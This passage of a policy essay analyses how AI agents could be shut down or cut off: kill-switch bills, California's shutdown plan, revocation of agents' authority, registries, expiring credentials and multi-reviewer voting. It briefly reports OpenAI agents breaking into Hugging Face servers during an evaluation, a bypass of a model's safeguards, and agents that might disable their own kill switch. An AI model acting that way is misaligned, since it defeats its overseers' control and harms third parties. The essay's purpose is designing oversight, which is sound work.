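- loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this. After notice and a hearing, the company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

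A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Operators whose agents ran on the model would get a warning but no right to petition.

This means delay hurts the company, whereas under the procedure suggested earlier for shopping agents, a block ends if the reviewer doesn't decide in time. Leaving an order in force makes sense when a system has killed ten people. It is harder to justify when a system has hidden an action or pursued an unintended goal, because the bill sets no minimum harm for either. The main protection in those cases is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

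The bill covers shutdowns by companies that offer models, not cut-offs by intermediaries such as Cloudflare. Homeland Security could use it against Cloudflare only if Cloudflare met the tests for a covered company, and the order would then concern Cloudflare's AI system rather than its list of verified agents. The bill's closest power to a cut-off is suspending a single account, which would stop an abusive operator from using a hosted model but not from running a downloaded copy.

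### Would it have reached the Hugging Face breach?

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, as written, probably would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents broke in during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while one of the models involved was unreleased.

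The opposing argument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, so a court would have to decide.

The text is dated July 13, before the breach became public, so whoever drafted the exception can't have had this case in mind. Congress could close the gap by covering any test that affects somebody else's systems. Even then, an order would have come too late to stop the break-in, which was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

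### Companies or the government

The AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave the company to decide when to use it. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle.

Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under both proposals the company would shut down the model itself, but they differ over what happens when it doesn't want to. A developer that shuts down its best model loses revenue while its competitors keep selling, so it has a reason to wait for better evidence. Kennedy's bill has no provision for a developer that waits too long.

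But the government can also act clumsily. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Some of the overblocking came from Anthropic's inability to tell users apart, but officials had still issued an order that the company couldn't carry out precisely. The department acted without a kill-switch law, so refusing to pass one wouldn't stop the government from cutting off access.

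Kennedy tried to speed up his bill on September 16 by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because a study could cause further delay. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill's merits.

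Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on September 24. Another bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with verification. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who backs the bill, complained in a press release quoted by ITPro that nobody can see the agents running in their networks "or verify who built them".

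On November 26, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, and told Bloomberg Government that this was possible. The year-end defence bill would be an obvious place to attach it, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three AI measures going into that bill restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment.

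The next Congress may be friendlier to kill-switch legislation. Democrats will control both houses, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

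California may move first. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order placed no requirements on companies, according to Mint's *California moves to explore ‘kill switch’ for advanced AI models*. The agencies' report, published in November, proposes letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, but the legislature would have to approve that power.

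The FRONTIER Act, as two House members introduced it, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block much of California's plan, though an emergency shutdown power doesn't clearly fall under any of these areas. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

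### The doubts about a switch

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella supports human-controlled kill switches for agents. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and called for continuous automated monitoring. In the password example, it takes two hours to notice the guessing and one minute to spread the block, so better monitoring could save far more time than a faster switch. A switch would still be needed to stop the attack once monitoring detected it.

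Some people at security companies doubt that a single switch could exist. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-security company Evoke Security, compared it to shutting down the whole internet. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it". This is a good argument against expecting a switch to stop AI in general, but a weaker one against a switch for one company's hosted model, which the company can stop on its own machines.

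Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, worries that if a developer suspends a model, work could stop overnight at the firms that depend on it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Smaller firms would still suffer most, because they are less likely to have a second supplier.

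IT Brew also raises the possibility that an agent able to escape its limits could disable its own kill switch. When an agent is resisting its operator, blocking it at other people's websites has an advantage over shutdown, because the agent would have to break into each site or imitate a human visitor to get around the block.

Rebholz suggests that companies control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert would give each group of agents its own identity so that a company can revoke one group's access without cutting off the others. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends credentials that expire automatically, so that an agent nobody is watching eventually loses access. All three work for companies that sell security services, but these measures need no new law or central authority.

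### Withdrawing an agent's authority

The person an agent acts for can also withdraw its authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this "the legal kill switch". They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

One proposal is to register every agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. A machine-readable contract, cryptographically attached to the agent, would set out what it may do. Software would check each action against the contract and the law in force at that moment. Revocation would end the agent's authority.

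Suppose the manufacturer whose purchasing agent is placing fraudulent orders revokes the agent's authority at 10:00, and the agent sends orders to two more suppliers at 10:05. One supplier checks the registry, sees the revocation, and refuses. The other ships the goods without checking. Under the ordinary law of agency, it might still be able to make the manufacturer pay if it reasonably believed the agent had authority. If the law instead made suppliers responsible for checking, the second supplier would bear the loss and probably check next time. A verified list doesn't give websites this incentive to check.

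Revocation by the person the agent acts for is also precise. If one shopper withdraws a shopping agent's authority, the agent can keep working for everyone else. The shopper doesn't have to prove misconduct, and the operator has little to appeal, because nobody has a right to keep acting for someone who has told them to stop.

But this doesn't help when the principal wants the harm, since a thief won't revoke the authority of an agent that is stealing for him. Revoking authority also doesn't stop an agent from running, so a hijacked one might keep using stored passwords at sites that don't check the registry. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and leave open how to govern the registry and whether the design works in practice. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. If most did, the registry would become a new chokepoint,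 because whoever ran it could shut an agent out by refusing to register it.

### Should one party detect, decide and enforce?

Cloudflare investigated the complaint about Perplexity's crawler, decided the case and removed the crawler from its list of verified bots, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Dividing these three tasks among separate organizations would make it harder for one company's mistake or commercial interest to determine the outcome, but each handover could take time.

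Under California's proposal, licensed independent organisations would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials would decide on a shutdown, the developer would carry it out, and a court could review it. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect before court review, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

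This would be faster than Lieu's bill because California could act on an imminent threat, while the federal department would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither deadline would stop an agent mid-attack, but under the 15-day deadline, a department that relied on the company for information might not learn of an incident for two weeks.

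When a second party must review a verification intermediary's blocks, the harm from that requirement depends mostly on whether the review comes before or after the block. Suppose the intermediary wants to block the agent with 10,000 users from login pages, which would stop 360 guesses an hour, and an independent reviewer needs six hours to check the evidence. The table covers a case in which the reviewer spots a mistaken accusation, while an operator without a reviewer needs 30 days to get one reversed.

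| Arrangement | Extra guesses if the accusation is right | Lost access to login pages if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary decides alone | 0 | 300,000 user-days |
| The reviewer must approve the block first | 2,160 | 0 |
| The intermediary blocks at once and the reviewer checks within six hours | 0 | 2,500 user-days |

Blocking an agent first and checking afterwards avoids most of the harm from both slow and fast-spreading breaches. For a slow breach, such as a crawler that ignores a site's request to wait between pages, requiring approval first would be better, because six hours of slower pages does less harm than a wrongful removal. For a worm that doubles the number of infected agents every hour, waiting six hours for approval would multiply the infections by 64.

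Some decisions can be made immediately because the parties can agree on the rule beforehand, as GitHub and Cloudflare did for leaked API tokens. That wouldn't work for an accusation that an agent's purpose is dishonest, because someone has to judge it.

A six-hour check would be much shallower than a full appeal, because the reviewer would see mainly the intermediary's evidence and the operator might be asleep. The check should catch errors like Spamhaus's in Latvia, where the listing hit the wrong organisation, but probably not a subtle misreading of traffic. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five full-time staff, so small intermediaries would have to share them.

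Who pays the reviewer also matters. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. An appeals body that depended on Cloudflare for its work would face the same pressure. California's advisers suggest that officials assign evaluations to auditors, so companies can't choose their own. Similarly, intermediaries could pay into a common fund, and a lottery could pick the reviewer for each case.

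Under this arrangement, websites would enforce blocks and could refuse any they thought unjustified, but few would check. For sites that follow a list automatically, the intermediary would still both decide on and enforce blocks during the first six hours, so the limits on what it can do alone matter most then. It could be limited to a narrow block that lapses unless the reviewer confirms it, with permanent removal left to the reviewer.

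Government orders to intermediaries should be rarer still, because one order to Cloudflare could block an agent from thousands of sites whose owners never saw the order. But if the intermediary's own process fails and an agent is about to cause deaths, a public authority needs some way to compel a block, since a private reviewer can't. California's limits on shutdown orders would suit this power too. Each order should also name the agent and enter a public log, at the latest when publishing it would no longer help an attacker, so that the agent's operator and users know which official to challenge.

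## Can distributed designs keep the safety benefit?

Even with outside reviewers, one intermediary would control the list that thousands of websites follow. Several designs would divide that control among more parties. They keep the safety benefit only if a block spreads quickly and covers most of the sites an agent attacks. In the earlier example, an agent makes 600 password guesses an hour, and a central block reaches the shops that receive 60 percent of those guesses in a minute.

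### Many registries

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes an open registry format, a plain text file in which each line gives the web address where one operator publishes its keys. Anyone can write one and put it on a file server or email it. A group of universities could list research crawlers, and a retailers' association could list shopping agents.

A site owner enters the addresses of the registries they trust in the web server's settings. The server downloads the registries, uses the operators' keys to check signed requests, and applies the owner's rule for agents listed in them. Operators can also publish a card with their name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests, so that a site can complain before it blocks them. Operators write these cards themselves, so a site can't assume the claims are true.

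A removal takes effect when a site next downloads the file. If sites do this once a day, the average wait is 12 hours, which raises the first day's total in the example from about 6,850 guesses to 11,160. Downloading the file every few minutes would prevent most of that increase.

Coverage is harder to preserve, because each registry has to learn about the abuse and act on it. A shop that accepts agents from three registries keeps admitting an abuser until all three have removed it. If each registry independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a removal, the chance that at least one still lists the agent is 27 percent. The shop can't refuse every agent missing from one registry, since that registry may never have considered it, so the registries would also need to publish blocklists.

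Lawful operators gain more. In an earlier example, 900 shops followed one list that wrongly refused 5 percent of new agents. Suppose the shops chose instead among three such registries that made their mistakes independently.

| | One registry for 900 shops | Three registries with 300 shops each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of shops lost | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of losing some shops | 5% | 14% |
| Chance of losing at least 600 | 5% | 0.7% |
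| Chance of losing all 900 | 5% | About 1 in 8,000 |

With three registries, an operator is more likely to be refused by at least one but far less likely to lose its whole market. No single registry can shut it out, by mistake or on purpose.

### Credentials that lapse

An intermediary could also cut off an agent by declining to renew its credential. Suppose each approved operator holds a credential that lasts an hour, and its software requests a new one as the old one expires. If the intermediary refuses a request, every site that requires a current credential will turn the agent away without needing to be notified.

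Web Bot Auth signatures also expire, but the operator makes them with its own key and can always make new ones. Expiry can cut an operator off only if someone else issues the credential.

On average, a credential has half its lifetime left when the intermediary decides to act. The table shows how many guesses the agent makes in that time and how a three-hour outage at the issuer would affect honest agents.

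| Lifetime | Average wait | Guesses during the wait | Honest agents locked out by the end of the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 25 | All |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 300 | All |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 7,200 | One in eight |

A short lifetime stops abusers sooner but makes the issuer's outages more harmful. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal suits long-running agents badly.

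Expiry is also a poor limit on an agent that works fast. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A credential good for 50 login attempts would stop the agent in the example after five minutes, even if nobody had noticed the attack. But if the agent spread its attempts over 300 shops, somebody would have to count them across all the shops.

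Credentials that expire unless renewed do little to prevent abuse of power. The issuer has the same control as the owner of a central list and can use it less visibly, because a refused renewal need not appear in any public directory. Having several issuers would weaken that control, but an agent refused by one could then keep operating with a credential from another.

### Warnings between intermediaries

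The OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, has developed the Shared Signals Framework for passing security warnings between organisations. Intermediaries could use something similar for agents. The intermediary that detects the password guessing would send the others a signed message naming the agent's key and the type of abuse. Each would check the signature, store the message and decide for itself whether to block the agent, restrict it or do nothing.

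Detection by one intermediary would then help them all, but each would still have to decide whether to block the agent. Suppose four intermediaries each protect shops that receive 15 percent of the guesses. If one blocks the agent at once and the other three spend two hours checking the warning, 540 more guesses get through than with a central block. The three could avoid this delay by blocking automatically, but a mistaken warning would then spread as fast as a mistaken removal from a central list.

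A warning can also arrive without having any effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with gateways, the servers that check an agent's permission before it can use something such as a database. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
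5. The gateways begin refusing the agent.
6. The agent's actions stop having any effect.

In their main test, two receivers each served four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two sets of machines.

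The test shows that a sender can get confirmation while half the gateways still admit the agent. It doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice, because the researchers caused the fault themselves and the share of calls that got through depended on how they had divided the calls among the gateways. In a further test, an AI agent chose its own next steps. With the fault in place, the gateways let through 344 calls after the revocation, and these made 145 changes to files or databases. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent tried.

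Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if every gateway has confirmed it and no later action has taken effect. Their method needs a fixed list of gateways, which Cloudflare could compile for its own network. Intermediaries that only exchange warnings would have no such list for each other's websites.

Reid and colleagues argue that revocations can't reliably reach everyone who might check a credential unless a central provider stays in touch with all of them. Revocation gets harder when an agent passes part of its authority to other agents. South describes token formats that let an agent do this without contacting the issuer. If the user then withdraws the first agent's permission, there is no clear way to revoke the tokens further down the chain.

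*NostrAgent* (2026) proposes making each grant of authority a signed, published record that points to the one above it. Revoking a grant means replacing its record with one marked as revoked. Anyone checking an agent follows the chain upwards and rejects the agent if any record is revoked, so revoking one grant also cancels every grant below it. But a website that sees only a copy of the record from before the revocation would still accept the agent.

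An earlier proposal, *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022), would spread revocations without a central service and let each party check credentials independently. It doesn't rely on the credential's holder to share a revocation, because the holder has an interest in hiding it. Such designs weaken the claim that revocation needs a central provider, but they can't guarantee delivery. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can force a disconnected gateway to learn of a revocation, a limit that also applies to central systems. However, a central provider does know which of its own sites it has failed to reach.

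Shared warnings also give attackers and competitors a way to make false accusations. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. If anyone could send warnings, one person could pose as hundreds of websites. Intermediaries would have to accept warnings only from parties they had checked, and the group that decided who qualified would gain some of the power the design was meant to spread. Intermediaries that act jointly may also face legal claims, and Reid and colleagues find no clear legal protection for an operator that halts activity across several platforms.

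### Two of three reviewers

Requiring several parties to approve each cut-off would make a single mistake or a single corrupt decision less harmful. Suppose each reviewer approves 5 percent of unjustified cut-offs and refuses 10 percent of needed ones. If three reviewers judge independently and two must agree, the chance that they approve an unjustified cut-off is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent

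The same calculation with 0.10 in place of 0.05 gives a 2.8 percent chance that they refuse a needed one.

| Approvals required | Unjustified cut-offs approved | Needed cut-offs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

With three reviewers, requiring two to agree is the only rule that reduces both kinds of mistake. The decision usually comes when the second reviewer answers, so if they reply after one, three and nine hours, it usually takes three hours. But the first two will disagree on 18 percent of needed cut-offs, and those decisions take nine hours.

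Voting can also be too slow. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) objects to a scheme that settles disputes about agents by voting, because one malicious action can empty a financial fund instantly. A temporary block should therefore come before the vote, as it should before a single reviewer's decision.

The low error rates depend on the reviewers making different mistakes, but all three would probably work from the intermediary's logs. Suppose errors in the logs mislead all three reviewers in 2 percent of unjustified cases, and the reviewers' other mistakes are independent. Each reviewer still has a 5 percent error rate, but the chance that at least two wrongly approve rises from 0.7 to about 2.3 percent. If all their mistakes came from the logs, three reviewers would have the same 5 percent error rate as one.

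Shared pressure could do more damage. Sheriff Dart wrote to both Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, and both gave in. If a threat made each of three reviewers 60 percent likely to approve an unjustified cut-off, the chance of at least two approving it would be 65 percent, so voting would make the mistake more likely than leaving the decision to one reviewer. If one reviewer is corrupt and always approves, an unjustified cut-off goes through when either of the other two makes a mistake. The chance of that is almost 10 percent, about twice the error rate of one honest reviewer.

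The group also needs a way to remove a bad member. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) describes a software framework in which several parties can revoke the approval of a program, but no one can revoke a revoker's own authority. This avoids cases where two revokers revoke each other and it is unclear whose decision should prevail. It also avoids having to work out which of a compromised revoker's past revocations were genuine. For agents, fixed terms would at least limit how long a bad reviewer could serve.

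### A public log of cut-offs

The public log suggested earlier for appeals could also name the reviewers who approved each cut-off. If each entry included a hash of the one before, anyone with a copy would notice if the log's owner deleted or changed an old entry. Websites could refuse to enforce any cut-off that wasn't in the log, which would make it harder to cut off an agent secretly.

*A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (2019) uses a similar shared record for people's credentials. The organisation that certifies someone writes any revocation to the record, and the service that checks credentials consults its own copy. A log of cut-offs could work the same way, sending each decision to sites as well as recording it. A site with an old copy would miss recent cut-offs.

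Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, shows what outsiders can learn from such a log. Its moderation service attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and publishes every label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) covers all 18.3 million labels from 2025. The median delay between a post and its label was about 7 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude".

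The researchers then judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 83.7 percent of the labels, but in the random sample they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled. This suggests the service caught only about 22 percent of harmful posts. Other people might have judged some posts differently. Still, outsiders could run this test on the service, and they can't run it on GIFCT's terrorism database.

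Bluesky's log gives the address of each labelled post but not its contents. Researchers could retrieve only 10.7 million of the 15.7 million labelled posts, so they couldn't check the rest. An entry about an agent would be similarly hard to check if the traffic records behind it had disappeared. The intermediary could publish a hash of the records and give the records themselves to a reviewer, who could later confirm that nobody had altered them.

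### Limiting a user without knowing who it is

Anonymous credentials would let a website stop one abusive user of an agent without learning that person's identity. In a scheme Cloudflare describes, the AI company that runs the agent knows its users from their logins and vouches for each of them. The site gives the user's agent a credential containing, say, 100 credits.

With each request, the agent proves that it has enough credits without revealing its balance. It also shows a random number that works only once, so it can't reuse an old credential. The site deducts credits for the request, perhaps 1 for an ordinary page and 20 for a failed login, and issues a new credential for the remainder, which nobody can link to the old one. If the site is confident that a request is part of an attack, it can decline to issue a new credential.

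Each of the shopping agent's five password guessers could make five wrong guesses at a shop before running out of credits, so the shop would face at most 25, and the other 9,995 users could keep shopping. A customer who forgot their password and guessed wrong five times would also be locked out, and the shop couldn't look up the case because it wouldn't know whose credits had run out.

The result is weaker if the abusers spread their guesses over 300 shops. With a separate allowance of 100 credits a day at each shop, they could make 7,500 of their 14,400 daily guesses. A single allowance shared across all the shops would reduce this to 25 guesses, but a shop that disliked price comparison could then use up a customer's credits for every shop. Cloudflare raises a similar concern about making revocation apply to every site, because a request that breaks one site's rules may be acceptable to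 others.

The current designs could also strengthen a chokepoint. A website needs the issuer's secret key to check a credential, so a credential issued by Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. Credentials that any website could check are possible, but they need more computing power. The AI company must also limit each person to one allowance, or an abuser could open new accounts to get more credits. If the company didn't do this, the issuer could stop trusting it, which would cut off all its users.

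### Do sites end up with the same list?

Even with many lists available, most sites might accept whichever one came with their security service. Bluesky provides some evidence for this. Anyone can run a labelling service there, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) counted 62 accounts offering one by May 2024, less than two months after the company allowed it. But Bluesky's own service applies to all of its nearly 40 million users from the moment they sign up, and users have to subscribe to any other service themselves. Singh and colleagues did not measure how many users do so.

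Bluesky also keeps central control over what users see. The company's software collects the labels from every service and applies them. To comply with national laws, the company has added labelling services for five countries, and users there can't switch them off. Only three of the five had issued any labels, 115 in total. The number is small, but governments can still act through the centre of a network that lets users choose their moderators.

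Mastodon is a social network of thousands of separately run servers with no central authority, and each server's moderators can block other servers. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, but 40 servers cited a connection to Facebook or its owner, Meta. The moderators evidently didn't all follow one standard.

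Many do use shared lists, though. Some require broad agreement, and one normally includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 chosen sources block it. Its owner doesn't name the sources, so outsiders can't tell whether they decided independently or copied each other. Two of the five shared lists in the study are also shorter versions of two others, so a server on four lists may have been reviewed only twice.

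Four of the 12 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed mentioned using FediCheck, a tool that can automatically apply lists from a single organisation. Others were more cautious. One feared that people would organise mass complaints against accounts they disliked, as already happens to some queer users on other networks. Two wanted to block mastodon.social, a very large server, because they thought its moderation was poor, but that would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. Registries might likewise hesitate to remove a popular agent for an offence that would get a small one removed.

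Mastodon shows that different lists can survive when the people using them care about the choice. The study doesn't count how many servers follow each list, so it can't rule out concentration. Mastodon moderators also spend time investigating other servers, which a typical shop owner is unlikely to do for agents, so Bluesky's default is probably a better guide to what shops would do.

If 700 of the 900 shops in the earlier example kept the default registry and the other two registries had 100 each, a new operator would again have a 5 percent chance of losing at least 700 shops. Security companies could prevent this by assigning new customers to registries in equal numbers and letting them switch. But a careless registry would then receive as many new customers as a careful one, so somebody would have to set a minimum standard. Cloudflare would have a commercial reason to set it too high for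 its rivals, so the outside reviewers would be better suited to setting it.
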